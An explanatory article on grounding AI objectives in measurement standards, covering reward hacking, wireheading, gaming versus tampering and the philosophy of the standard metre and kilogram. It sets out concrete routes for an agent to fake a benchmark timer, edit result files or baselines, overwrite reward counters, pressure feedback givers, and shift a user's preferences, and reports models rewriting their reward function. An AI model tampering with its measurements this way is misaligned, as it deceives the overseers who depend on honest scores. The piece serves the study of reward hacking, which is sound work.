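# Grounding AI objectives in physical measurement standards

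## From a quantity in the world to a number that scores an AI

Grounding an AI objective in a physical measurement standard means stating what an AI system should achieve as a measurable property of the world, such as a running time or a mass, and tying the measurement to a reference that the system cannot alter. The subject lies between metrology, the science of measurement, and AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Grounding is needed because a system that works towards a number can sometimes reach it without achieving what its designer wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the hypothetical example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes. Instead of cleaning, the robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes. The paper calls this kind of solution reward hacking.

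An *agent* is an AI system that acts, for instance by running commands or editing files, and uses the results to choose its next step. Today's agents are mostly language models inside a harness, the software that connects the model to a computer. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of whether agents can work for a requested length of time, uses the word in this sense. The *objective* is what the agent should bring about, in whatever form its designer has written it down. The *reward* is the number that stands in for success at the objective, and *optimisation* is the search for actions, or for versions of the model itself, that increase this number. The search uses only the reward, so when two courses of action earn the same reward, it does not favour the one the designer would have chosen.

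### A program, a timer and a score

Suppose an agent must speed up a program that takes 60 seconds to run, without changing the program's output. A timer measures how long the new version takes, and a formula turns that time into a score.

This is ordinary work for AI agents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave 16 of them 32 such tasks, most of them from scientific computing, with eight hours for each. They scored every correct program by the fraction of the running time that it saved:

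reward = 1 − T/B

Here B is the running time of the original program (the baseline) and T is that of the new one. An incorrect program gets a reward of 0, and the reward is never negative. If the original takes 60 seconds, a new program that takes 30 gets 0.5, and one that still takes 60 gets 0. But if the new program takes 60 seconds and the timer reports 6, the reward is 1 − 6/60 = 0.9. The best agent in the study averaged 0.674 over the 32 tasks, whereas a false tenfold speedup on every task would have averaged 0.9.

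The same false reading also raises scores under other formulas. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), another test of agents that speed up code, the score is the baseline's median running time divided by the new program's, so the false 6 turns a score of 1 into a score of 10. False readings may affect training as well as rankings. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes training models to write programs for graphics processors, using a reward that includes the measured speedup on a logarithmic scale, capped at sixteenfold. A false tenfold speedup is below that cap, so training would reinforce whatever behaviour produced it.

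### Where a false 6 can come from

Running the program leads to a reward through a chain of things that people have agreed on, built or programmed. Metrologists have exact terms for most of the links in this chain. These terms are defined in the International Vocabulary of Metrology, maintained by the JCGM, a joint committee of eight organisations.

The chain starts with a *quantity*. ISO's *Quantities and units*, the first chapter of the third edition of its metrology vocabulary, defines a quantity as a property of a phenomenon, body or substance whose magnitude can be expressed as a number and a reference. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft of a fourth edition, drops the word "magnitude" and defines quantities by the comparisons they allow, but the difference doesn't affect the timer task. The quantity in that task is the time between the start of the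 program and its end. An agent that cuts this time to 6 seconds by finding a better algorithm has earned its score of 0.9. At every later link in the chain, the number 6 can appear even though the program is as slow as before.

The *unit* is a quantity that people adopt by convention as a reference for comparing others of the same kind. The number in a measurement is the quantity divided by the unit, so it shrinks as the unit grows. A mass of 5,700 grams, for example, is also 5.7 kilograms. The unit of time is the second, and the *SI unit* page of BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, gives its length as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation of the caesium-133 atom. The slow program therefore runs for about 552 billion periods. If the second were ten times as long, the same run would last 6 seconds, but the program would still finish at the same moment.

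A change of unit and of nothing else has a pure example, and it is a joke. On 1 April 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a proposal for delaying the arrival of dangerous systems. Korzekwa (2023), in *A policy guaranteed to increase AI timelines*, began from the common opinion that powerful AI would be safer if it arrived many years from now rather than few. One policy guarantees more years: cut the second from 9,192,631,770 caesium periods to 919,263,177. A year is then a tenth as long, if it keeps its number of seconds, and an AI that was seven years away is seventy years away and arrives on the same morning. (Korzekwa wants a larger number and so shrinks the unit. The agent in the timer task wants a smaller one and has to stretch it.)

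Korzekwa gives deadpan answers to objections. AI laboratories might work harder on noticing that their research takes ten times as long, but probably not ten times harder, and executives who learn that they will live for hundreds of years may take the distant future more seriously. New textbooks and clocks would be expensive, so perhaps the authorities should make the change in secret, or let most people go on using the old second unofficially. But the redefinition would not delay AI whether or not people used it, because the number of years only stands in for the time available to prepare. *La seconde va être redéfinie d'ici 2030* (Ruher, 2026) reports that metrologists do want to redefine the second by 2030, but their reason is that newer clocks are up to a hundred times more precise.

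At this link, the program does take 6 of the new seconds, so the clock and the record are both right. But the designer still has a slow program, because "6 seconds" now means a different duration from the one the designer intended.

Scores like the one in *Accelerate Bench* have some protection against this, because T/B is a ratio of two times and the unit cancels. If the evaluator times both the old and new programs after the redefinition, each takes 6 seconds and the reward is 0. The trick works only if somebody stored the baseline earlier as the bare number 60, or set a fixed target such as "under ten seconds".

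Before a definition can be used to set a clock, somebody has to build a *standard*, which JCGM's *measurement standard* entry describes as a realisation of the definition, with a stated value and uncertainty, that serves as a reference. One of the entry's examples is a caesium standard with a relative uncertainty of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about a tenth of a trillionth of a second over a 60-second run. Laboratories calibrate other clocks against such a device, and further clocks against those, down to the timer that scores the agent. When this chain of calibrations is documented and unbroken, the result has *metrological traceability*, as JCGM's entry of that name defines it.

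If somebody tampers with the standard so that it emits a pulse every ten seconds but is still labeled as emitting one per second, a timer that takes its rate from it will count 6 pulses during the program's run and wrongly show 6 seconds. The definition of the second has not changed, and the program still takes 60 seconds. The paperwork can still be in order, because traceability only establishes which reference a result depends on. If that reference has become faulty since it was last compared with others, calibration passes the error down the chain.

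The *instrument* is simpler to interfere with. JCGM defines it as a device used for making measurements, alone or together with other devices. A computer's timer typically counts the oscillations of a crystal and divides the count by the crystal's frequency. If the crystal oscillates ten million times a second, the slow program produces a count of 600 million, which gives a time of 60 seconds. A cheat could change the stored frequency to a hundred million, so that the same count gives 6 seconds, or could leave the frequency alone and freeze the counter for 54 of the 60 seconds. The second method works better because the clock must be wrong only while the new program runs. If the clock is always slow, it also shortens a baseline that the evaluator measures afresh, and the ratio is again 1. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that agents writing code for graphics processors have found ways around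 a timer without any human suggesting it.

The *reading* is the instrument's output. Metrologists call it the "indication", and according to JCGM's *indication* entry it may be shown on a display or transferred to another device. The instrument may also record it, according to JCGM's *indicating measuring instrument* entry. In an automated test, no person watches a display. The timer writes its reading to a file, and a scoring program reads it from there. Even if the unit, the standard and the clock are all sound and the reading is a correct 60, someone who can edit the file can change it to 6 by deleting the zero.

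The scoring program also has inputs besides T, such as the stored baseline. Changing the baseline from 60 to 600 raises the score for a correctly measured T of 60 from 0 to 1 − 60/600 = 0.9. The last step after the stored score is the reward, the number that the training process receives. An agent that could write 0.9 there directly would need neither the timer nor the scoring program.

All of these routes produce the same 0.9, so the score doesn't show which one the agent took. They differ greatly in how much else they affect. Redefining the second would change the readings of every clock in the world, and the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the intergovernmental body that adopts the units, would have to vote for it. Altering a standard would mislead every laboratory that relies on it, and some of them would notice. Altering a file affects one test on one computer and requires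 only permission to write to the file. An agent therefore has the least reason to tamper with the links that international agreement protects best.

Designers can put some of the lower links out of the agent's reach. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used a timer and a grader outside the container, the closed-off software environment in which each agent ran, to measure how long their agents worked. An agent could look up the time, but it could not see or change the running time that the researchers recorded.

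### Errors that somebody gains by

JCGM's *measurement error* entry defines error as the measured value minus a reference value. For the slow program, that is 6 − 60 = −54 seconds. A faulty crystal or a deliberate change to the clock can produce the same −54 in a single measurement, and the definition does not distinguish between them.

Random errors and errors that somebody gains from behave differently when a measurement is repeated. Liu and colleagues ran the unmodified version of each of their 32 programs through the official test, so the correct speedup was exactly 1. The measured values ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. Errors like these come from normal variation in how computers run. They fall on both sides of the true value, mostly close to it, and an evaluator can expect to reduce them by repeating the measurement and taking the median. An error that exists because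 somebody gains from it always falls on the side that benefits them. Ten runs on the altered clock all give 6, so it may look better than an accurate clock by the usual signs of quality, such as agreement between repetitions. This kind of error can also return after it is fixed, because an agent that has lost one source of false readings can look for another, whereas a fault in a clock's crystal is gone once the crystal is repaired.

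The line between accidental errors and those that occur "because somebody gains by it" is less sharp than this suggests. The reward in *Accelerate Bench* cannot go below zero, so the unlucky program at 0.923 receives no penalty, while the lucky one at 1.017 receives a reward of a little under 0.02 for no improvement at all. If an agent times a hundred copies of the same program and keeps the one with the best time, accidental errors raise its reward even though nobody has tampered with the clock. Liu and colleagues guard against this by having a separate verifier time the final submission again, so that a lucky result during practice does not count. "Because somebody gains by it" should therefore cover any process that keeps the errors that raise the reward and discards the others, whether that process is an agent trying to deceive or a round of training with no intent behind it.

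Amodei and colleagues count reward hacking among the *accidents* of machine learning, by which they mean unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. When the robot blinds itself, that is an accident in this sense, because its designer didn't intend it. The robot's resulting report of a clean office is also a motivated measurement error, because it arose from the fact that it increases the robot's reward.

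Metrology developed mainly to deal with errors that nobody wanted. When the metal objects that defined its units turned out to drift, metrologists redefined the units using constants of nature, which no laboratory can alter. An AI objective that mentions 6 seconds already benefits from this work, because the second is defined by a property of the caesium atom that no agent can change. But the reward reaches the agent only through a clock, a file and a scoring program, and no constant of nature fixes how these behave. Can a designer tie an objective to something the agent cannot change, when the agent gains by changing whatever lies in between?

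## Tampering with a measurement and gaming a specification

Whether an agent has tampered with a measurement depends on what it changes. *Tampering* means changing the process that produces a reading so that the reading no longer tracks the quantity. Recalibrating a barometer changes the process but is not tampering, because the barometer then tracks air pressure better. Using a better algorithm in the timer task is not tampering either, because it changes the reading only by changing the quantity, as the designer asked. An agent can also fail its designer without tampering, by actually changing the quantity that the objective names when the designer cared about something else.

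In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Stuart Armstrong looked for the boundary between wireheading and other failures by imagining a weather-controlling AI that is rewarded for raising air pressure. (*Wireheading* first meant stimulating part of a person's brain in place of real experiences. AI researchers use the word loosely for systems that tamper with their own reward.) The AI could overwrite the counter that stores its reward, interfere with the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal the wire carries. It could also take over the world's barometers and set them all to a record high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading. He concludes that filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide until the pressure rose would be a different kind of failure.

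Adding about 50 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere would raise air pressure at the ground by one per cent, because that pressure comes from the weight of the air above. Every barometer on Earth would correctly show the increase. The designer presumably wanted higher pressure because it tends to bring fine weather, but didn't think to specify that the air must remain breathable.

### A narrow measurement channel

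Armstrong defines wireheading in terms of a goal, which the designer may never have written down. An agent wireheads if it manipulates a *narrow measurement channel* instead of moving towards the goal. Such a channel is something that people rely on to measure the goal and that stops measuring it once the agent has interfered. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing being measured. A counter, a wire and the air inside a few thousand domes are all tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide plan changes the atmosphere itself.

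Whether an act is wireheading depends on the designer's goal, so the same act can be wireheading for one designer and success for another. If someone enters an AI in a contest and cares only about the score, not how the AI gets it, then seizing control of the scoring counts as success.

Armstrong rejects a broader definition, under which wireheading is any gap between what the designer values and the substitute the agent calculates from its model of the world. If the weather AI's model left out what air is made of, pumping out carbon dioxide would count as wireheading, because the model wouldn't distinguish the new atmosphere from a good one. Almost any badly chosen objective would qualify for the same reason.

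The word "narrow" has no precise boundary. Enclosing the whole planet in one dome and pumping in extra air would not be wireheading, since the pressure would rise everywhere that people live. But thousands of small domes could grow and merge into that single dome, and at some point along the way they would stop counting as wireheading. Armstrong accepts this and concludes that ambiguous cases must exist.

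A comment under the post objects that no agent would build the ambiguous domes. An agent that maximises barometer readings builds small domes, an agent that maximises pressure over the whole surface builds one large dome, and no reasonably simple objective in between leads to medium-sized ones. The reason is that the best course of action doesn't change smoothly when the objective does. A small calculation makes this concrete. Let the domes cover a share *a* of the Earth's surface, where the smallest domes that hold every barometer cover almost none of it. Give the barometers a weight of 1 − w and the surface as a whole a weight of w, and let the cost of building be c times the area:

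reward = (1 − w) + w·a − c·a

The barometers are all under domes whatever the value of *a*, so the choice of *a* affects only the term (w − c)·a. The smallest domes are best if w is below c, and a dome over everything is best if w is above c. A small change in w can therefore move the agent from one extreme to the other while barely changing its reward. With c at 0.3, an agent with w = 0.29 builds tiny domes and gets a reward of 0.71, while an agent with w = 0.31 encloses the planet and gets 0.70.

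Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that this pattern is general. When the reward function changes slightly, the value of acting optimally changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. The optimal behaviour itself has no such limit and can jump wherever two courses of action are nearly tied. (The jumps disappear if the agent also earns something for keeping its choices partly random, at some cost to its performance.)

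But the jump in the dome example depends on every square kilometre costing the same, which weakens the objection. If the cost grows with the square of the area, c·a², the best share is w/(2c), which rises smoothly with w. At c = 1 and w = 0.5, the agent covers a quarter of the planet. The objection is also about which domes an optimal agent would build, whereas Armstrong's point was about how to classify them, which a designer who came across a medium-sized dome would still have to do.

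Under Armstrong's definition, a school that altered its pupils' examination marks would be wireheading, but a school that "taught to the test" by drilling them in whatever the examination covers clearly would not. The pupils may get a narrower education, but they do learn those skills and facts, and teachers would do much of the same work without an examination.

The definition works less well for CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. An AI agent that was meant to race round the course found that it could score more by going in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Armstrong thinks this is probably not wireheading, because the game contains little besides driving around and hitting targets, which the agent was doing. The same trick in SimCity, where the score reflects how well a player builds and runs a whole city, would look more like control of a narrow channel. But in both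 games the score counter still counts exactly what it was programmed to count. The CoastRunners score was already a poor measure of racing before the agent played, so it is hard to say that the agent stopped it from measuring anything. Armstrong's verdict depends on how much else the game contains, which is little help to a designer who has to repair the scoring.

### Gaming and tampering

Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, suggested a clearer distinction in another comment on Armstrong's post. He uses "reward hacking" for every case in which the reward differs from true performance. An agent is *gaming* if it exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, and *tampering* if it modifies that process. The boat's circling is gaming, and the same trick in SimCity would be too. Leike, Krueger and colleagues had drawn the same distinction a year earlier in *Scalable agent alignment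 via reward modeling* (2018).

Everitt divides tampering by its target, which may be the reward function (the program that turns information into a reward), the function's inputs, or the people whose feedback shapes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives exact definitions and analyzes when an agent gains by tampering. A designer who installs a reward function assumes that certain conditions will hold, for instance that nobody rewrites its code or interferes with the feedback that trains it. Tampering with the function means influencing it by making one of those conditions fail. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a grid of squares is meant to collect diamonds, but its program wrongly rewards rocks until the agent walks past a user who corrects it. Walking around the user counts as tampering, even though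 the agent has altered nothing.

Tampering with inputs means changing how they depend on the facts that matter to the task, beyond the range the designer intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera records, but stays within that range. A self-driving car tampers with its inputs if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Everitt and colleagues have good reason to restrict the definition to facts that matter to the task, because an agent can tamper with an input while the sensor still works correctly. If an agent holds a picture of a diamond in front of its camera, the camera still records what is in front of it, but the recording no longer depends on whether a real diamond is there. The domes work in the same way, since each barometer still gives the correct pressure of the air around it.

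The following table shows the results of applying the division to the weather AI. The last column shows what a barometer would read in the open air, far from the AI and its domes.

| What the AI does | What it interferes with | Barometer out of the AI's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the reward counter or changes the signal on its wire | The output of the reward function | No change |
| Threatens the people who set the signal | The people giving feedback | No change |
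| Sets the barometers to a record high | The inputs | No change |
| Builds a dome around each barometer | The inputs | No change |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Nothing (this is gaming) | Higher |

Other researchers use the terms differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) applies "specification gaming" to any high-scoring action that developers or users did not intend, which includes tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) treats tampering as one type of specification gaming, in which an AI subverts several measurements at once. One of its examples is a short program in which a robber takes a diamond from a vault while three tests check that it is still there. The robber leaves a rock that is just as hard, and other code has already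 replaced the shine test and the vault's description of its contents with fixed answers. The hardness test correctly measures the wrong object, like a barometer under a dome, while the other two tests are like barometers set by hand.

Some cases are hard to classify even under the narrow sense of "tampering". Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had models act as customer service agents and told them to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model can raise its average rating by withholding the link from angry customers. This looks like gaming, because every rating received is honest and the rating system works as before. But on Everitt's definition it is tampering with the inputs, because the model has chosen whom to measure and the average no longer tracks how satisfied the customers are. The case is similar to that of the agent that times a program a hundred times and keeps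 the best result.

Neglect is even harder to classify. Suppose the weather AI is in charge of maintaining the barometers, notices that they drift upwards with age, and stops servicing them. In *REALab*, which describes a simulated world for studying tampering, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) admit that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep a measurement working. They measure the difference between the value the system stored and the value the agent later received, and compare it with the difference for a baseline agent.

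Gaming and tampering are both instances of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes a worse guide to what people care about once somebody has a reason to raise the measure itself. They tend to do whatever raises it most easily, which is often not the improvement it used to indicate. Armstrong notes that all wireheading falls under the law, since the agent is always maximising a stand-in for the goal, but that teaching to the test falls under it without being wireheading.

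### Where a better standard helps

Another reader of Armstrong's post asked why anybody should separate wireheading from the rest of reward hacking, arguing that the cure is always a reward that matches the real goal. Leike and colleagues distinguish gaming from tampering because the remedies may differ. Gaming exploits an inaccurate reward function, so the remedy is to make the function more accurate. Tampering bypasses or alters the function, however accurate it is, so the remedy may be to make the software, hardware and feedback more secure. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that manages an economy and is rewarded for good economic indicators. If the indicators omit something important, the AI may sacrifice it, and the designer needs a better list of indicators. A better list would not help if the AI instead influenced how surveys count the unemployed.

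The two problems are linked in practice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues that trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function, though in fewer than one per cent of cases. Removing opportunities for gaming may therefore reduce tampering too, but it would not stop an agent that came to tamper in some other way.

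A measurement standard is a remedy for tampering. If the AI has set the barometers to a record high, comparing one of them with a sound standard exposes the error. The same check doesn't detect the domes, because a barometer taken out of its dome works perfectly. (In one comment on Armstrong's post, the AI destroys all the barometers and drops a single new one into the core of Jupiter, where a high reading would be correct.) To detect the domes, the designer needs to compare the reward with readings from a good barometer in a place the AI can't reach. This comparison would expose every kind of tampering in the table.

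REALab contains a small example of what a fixed reference can achieve. It can store an agent's reward as the distance between two blocks, a base block and an offset block. To record a reward of 3, the system puts the offset block 3 units from the base block's original position. To read the reward, it measures the offset block's distance from the base block's current position. If the agent pushes the offset block, the next update puts it back. If the agent pushes the base block 10 units away from the offset block, every later reading is 10 too high. Fixing the base block to the floor would prevent this permanent error, but the agent could still push the offset block after each update.

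Neither a better standard nor a barometer out of the AI's reach would help against the carbon dioxide plan, because the pressure really would have risen and both would correctly show it. The designer could add a limit on carbon dioxide to the objective, and a good standard would make that limit reliable too, but the AI could switch to nitrogen. Standards don't determine which quantities an objective should include, and some of the things people care about have no agreed measure. The timer task has the same weakness. A program that has stored the answers to the test's inputs may really finish in 6 seconds with the right output, as a caesium clock would also show, and still be useless for anything else.

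## Objectives that name a particular object: the standard metre

Even an objective that names the right quantity has to express it in some unit, and the unit may depend on an object that the agent can alter. If an AI system must accumulate kilograms of gold, its objective depends on what "kilogram" means. Until 2019 it officially meant the mass of one metal cylinder in a vault outside Paris. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a change in such an object changes the unit or only means that the object no longer measures exactly one unit. They have mostly discussed the metre, which a metal bar defined until 1960.

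### A bar compared with itself

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the puzzle in section 50 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He wrote that the standard metre in Paris is the one thing of which nobody can say either that it is one metre long or that it is not. He added that this gives the bar no remarkable property and only marks its "peculiar role" in measuring with a metre-rule. In the same section, he gave a parallel example in which "sepia" means the colour of a sample sealed away in Paris. It then makes no sense to say that the sample is sepia or that it isn't, because people use the sample to describe the colours of other things.

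*The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre* (Müller, 2023) spells out a view of length that makes the remark easier to follow. On this view, to call something x metres long is to point at the bar and say that the thing is x times as long as this. A table is two metres long if it is twice as long as the bar. Applied to the bar itself, the formula gives "this is as long as this", which is true whatever happens to the bar and conveys no information. Elsewhere in the book, Wittgenstein imagines people who claim to know how tall they are and lay a hand on top of their heads to prove it.

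Müller doubts that Wittgenstein believed the claim about the metre. Section 50 is mainly about whether the simplest elements of a language can be said to exist, and it mentions the metre only once, as an illustration. But other philosophers have defended the claim. Maguire and Maguire (2018), in *On the Measurability of Measurement Standards*, set out Pollock's defence, which holds that measuring is only comparing an object with an arbitrarily chosen standard. On this view, the bar is the criterion for being a metre long, and it makes no sense to apply a criterion to itself.

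### Naming a length

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke replied that Wittgenstein must be wrong. If the bar is 39.37 inches long, he asked, why isn't it one metre long?

Kripke's explanation relies on a distinction between two things a definition can do. It can give the meaning of "one metre", so that the phrase is short for "the length of the bar". Or it can *fix the reference*, which means that somebody uses the bar to pick out the length it happens to have at a stated time t₀ and names that length "one metre". The name then keeps referring to that length, even if the bar later changes length or is destroyed.

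Kripke calls a name of this kind a *rigid designator*, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. "Nixon" is rigid because nobody else could have been Nixon, whereas "the US President in 1970" would have referred to Hubert Humphrey if he had won the 1968 election. "One metre" is also rigid, but "the length of the bar at t₀" is not, since the bar would have been longer at t₀ if somebody had heated it. So the bar might not have been a metre long at t₀, even though its length at that moment was used to define the metre.

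Stephen Law (2005), in *Systems of Measurement*, states the two definitions exactly. The first says that an object is a metre long at a time, in a possible situation, if and only if it is as long as the bar is at that time in that situation. The second says that it must be as long as the bar actually was at t₀. Law tests them by supposing that every kilogram weight loses a tenth of its weight overnight while everything else stays the same. It seems right to say that the weights now weigh 0.9 kilograms, and wrong to say that everything else has become heavier. Only the second kind of definition, which refers to the standard at a stated time, gives that answer.

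In *Who Is Afraid of Truth Gaps*, Mácha replies on Wittgenstein's behalf that anyone who measures the bar in feet or inches is treating it as an ordinary object, so it is not a standard for that measurement. While the bar is the standard, people have agreed to count any change in its length relative to another object as a change in the other object. Mácha considers both ways of defining the metre admissible. If so, intuitions about overnight shrinkage show which convention people use, and a community could adopt the other one.

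Kripke also concluded that whoever fixes the reference knows without any investigation that the bar is one metre long at t₀, which many philosophers have found surprising. Salmon (1988), in *How to Measure the Standard Metre*, disagrees. A person could introduce the word "metre" after only hearing about the bar, perhaps with a badly mistaken idea of its size. This person would know that "one metre" names whatever length the bar has, but someone would still have to look at the bar to learn that it has that particular length. Similarly, the designer of an objective settles which amount it refers to by naming an object and a time, but may have no idea how large that amount is.

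### The bar falls off the table

Müller's main complaint is about history. Suppose the standard metre falls off a table, bends and becomes 0.1 per cent shorter. If "x metres long" means "x times as long as that bar", the bar is still a metre long and everything else has grown. The distance from London to New York, about 5,570 kilometres, has increased by more than five kilometres, and sound travels faster. A two-metre pipe is now longer than two metres, though it still fits into the same car because the car has grown too. In practice, people would say that the bar was damaged, not that everything else had changed.

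One could try to save the definition by adding that the bar counts as the standard only while it is straight. Müller answers that bars shrink in other ways, as the metre bar of 1799 did when repeated use wore down its ends, so the definition would need more conditions. Eventually it would have to require that the bar's length has not changed, which nobody can check if the bar is the only standard.

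Metrologists could check whether the standard metre bar had changed length because they never relied on a single bar. The makers of the 1799 metre also produced three platinum copies and many in other materials. The bar that replaced it in 1889 was one of a few dozen, and most of the others went to different countries. Later comparisons showed that the official bar had shrunk by half a micrometre, which would be meaningless if the bar were a metre long by definition. Müller concludes that the special role philosophers give to one bar belongs to the whole network of copies, comparisons and procedures.

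Maguire and Maguire reach a similar view by asking what people want from a standard. They imagine a dictator who makes the length of his own beard the unit of length. Buildings and bridges might collapse as a result. A measurement is useful only if it helps to predict what will happen, such as whether a desk will go through a door. A standard's markings may be arbitrary, but it must be stable, and anyone who finds a more stable object can use it to measure the old standard. The measurement procedure also matters. In 1927 metrologists changed how the metre was to be measured, without touching the bar or its markings, by specifying that the bar should rest on two cylinders 571 millimetres apart.

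This history is strong evidence against the view that "metre" ever meant "the present length of that bar". It is a weaker objection to Kripke, who asks readers in a footnote to suppose that the bar is the only standard in use. The distinction between giving a meaning and fixing a reference still holds, even if the real metre is a poor example of it.

Law considers defining a unit by the network itself, as the length of the majority of a set of measuring sticks. Shortening one stick would then leave the unit unchanged. But if Martians shaved a tenth off every metre rule on Earth overnight, it would be natural to say that the rules were now 0.9 metres long. The majority definition implies that they would still be one metre long.

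An AI objective lacks the protection that human interpretation always gave the metre. Müller points out that people interpret a law in the light of its purpose, so no court would have accepted that a dent in the metre bar had changed the location of New York. Müller also grants that a community could take its prototype literally. In Müller's example, members of a cult might have to wear bracelets in the colour of a sacred sample. If the sample faded, they would conclude that their bracelets had changed colour and buy new ones. A scoring program that divides one mass by another is closer to the cult than to the metrologists, because it does the division whether or not the result serves its purpose.

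### A thousand kilograms of gold

Suppose an agent holds 1,000 kilograms of gold, aims to hold as many kilograms of gold as possible, and can file metal off the prototype kilogram.

If "kilogram" means the present mass of the prototype, the agent's holding is

kilograms of gold = mass of the gold ÷ present mass of the prototype

Filing 1 per cent off the prototype raises the holding to 1,000/0.99, or about 1,010.1 kilograms, although the agent has no more gold than before. Filing away half of the prototype doubles the holding to 2,000 kilograms, and filing it down to a single gram gives a million. There is no best place to stop, because each further stroke of the file raises the number until nothing is left and the word "kilogram" no longer refers to anything. An agent that had to keep its emissions below a certain number of kilograms could instead plate the prototype with extra metal.

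An accurate balance that compares the gold with the filed prototype will correctly give 1,010.1. Under this interpretation, the agent has met its objective better than before.

If "kilogram" instead means the mass that the prototype had at noon on 1 January 2000, filing the cylinder today doesn't change that mass. The agent still holds 1,000 kilograms of gold, along with a cylinder that weighs 0.99 kilograms. The same is true if "kilogram" means a fixed multiple of a constant of nature, as it has since 2019, because the constant doesn't depend on the cylinder. Under either definition, the agent can reach 1,010.1 kilograms only by acquiring another 10.1 kilograms of gold. A balance that showed 1,010.1 kilograms without the extra gold would be wrong by 10.1 kilograms, and somebody might find the error.

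A majority definition of the kilogram, such as the median mass of the prototype and six copies, makes cheating harder. Filing three of the seven cylinders has no effect, but filing four gives a reading of 1,010.1, so an agent that can reach four has as much to gain as before.

The same choice arises when the named object is a person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that chooses whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates them at first, so the first one he sees scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. Over ten turns, a system that scores each turn by Bob's preferences at that moment can earn −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. Like the agent with the file, it does best by changing the preferences that define its success.

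Scoring every turn by Bob's initial preferences removes this gain. But if Bob starts as a believer, the best policy is to keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has a related problem. It gains nothing from having a different function later, but in Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, it may keep collecting rocks by avoiding the user who would correct it. Specifying a time is safer for a kilogram than for a person, because nobody needs the kilogram of 2000 to improve, but people often have good reasons to change their minds.

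### Finding out what the prototype used to weigh

Filing down the prototype now can't change the mass it had in 2000. But an evaluator weighing gold today has no way to balance it against the cylinder as it was in 2000. According to a National Review post about the kilogram, the drawback of including a time in the definition is that people can no longer point to a single object as the standard.

Mácha objects that Kripke explains how somebody picks out a length at t₀ but not how anybody keeps track of it afterwards. Gold is easier to track, because later investigators can use atomic theory to work out what a new sample must have in common with the first one. A bare length has no inner structure for them to look for. Mácha reports that Kuusela, in the same volume, argues that nobody can later measure the length the bar had at t₀.

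This goes too far if it means that nobody can have good evidence of the earlier length, since a careful copy is good evidence. But the evidence has to survive until now, and the agent may be able to tamper with it. Suppose the evaluator has a copy of the prototype and a record from 2000 that the two had exactly the same mass. On a balance, the gold has 1,000 times the mass of the copy, so the result is 1,000 kilograms. If the agent files 1 per cent off the copy, the result becomes 1,010.1 kilograms. The result is the same if the agent instead leaves the copy alone and changes its recorded mass to 1.0101 times that of the prototype. In both cases the agent receives a higher score, although the gold still amounts to 1,000 kilograms in the intended sense.

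Extra copies help as long as some of them are out of the agent's reach. The evaluator has reason to suspect a copy that is 1 per cent lighter than the other six, but comparing the copies won't reveal the change if the agent has filed all seven equally. Salmon notes that people can check a standard against a duplicate only if they have reason to believe that the duplicate has not changed. That belief is reasonable when the cylinders are in a locked vault and nobody gains by altering them. If an agent gains by filing them, the evaluator would need to compare them with something else, such as a litre of water, which would be enough to detect a 1 per cent change.

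The stated time can cause trouble too, because somebody has to know what condition the object was in at that moment. Müller asks when exactly anyone fixed the length of the metre. The obvious candidate is 22 June 1799, when officials presented the standard metre to the public, but the bar was unfinished and went back to the workshop for another nine months of polishing. The definition also applied to the bar at the temperature of melting ice, and there is no report that anyone kept it at that temperature that day.

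Even complete and honest records may not settle what an objective refers to. Law imagines two groups who share a measuring stick and define their unit as its length on the same date. One group keeps a park and the other studies the stars. Over a month, the planet and everything on it shrink by a tenth. The park keepers can truly say that the stick is still one unit long, because it matches their flowerbeds as well as ever, while the astronomers can truly say that it is now 0.9 units long. Each group judges "the same length as before" against its own background, which depends on what it uses the measurements for. Law thinks the metre is probably relative to some background too, but doesn't rule out an absolute length that depends on none. An agent that can only file a few cylinders doesn't change any such background. If Law is right about the metre, an agent that could change everything its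 designer uses for comparison might make it unclear what the objective refers to, even if the objective specifies the date.

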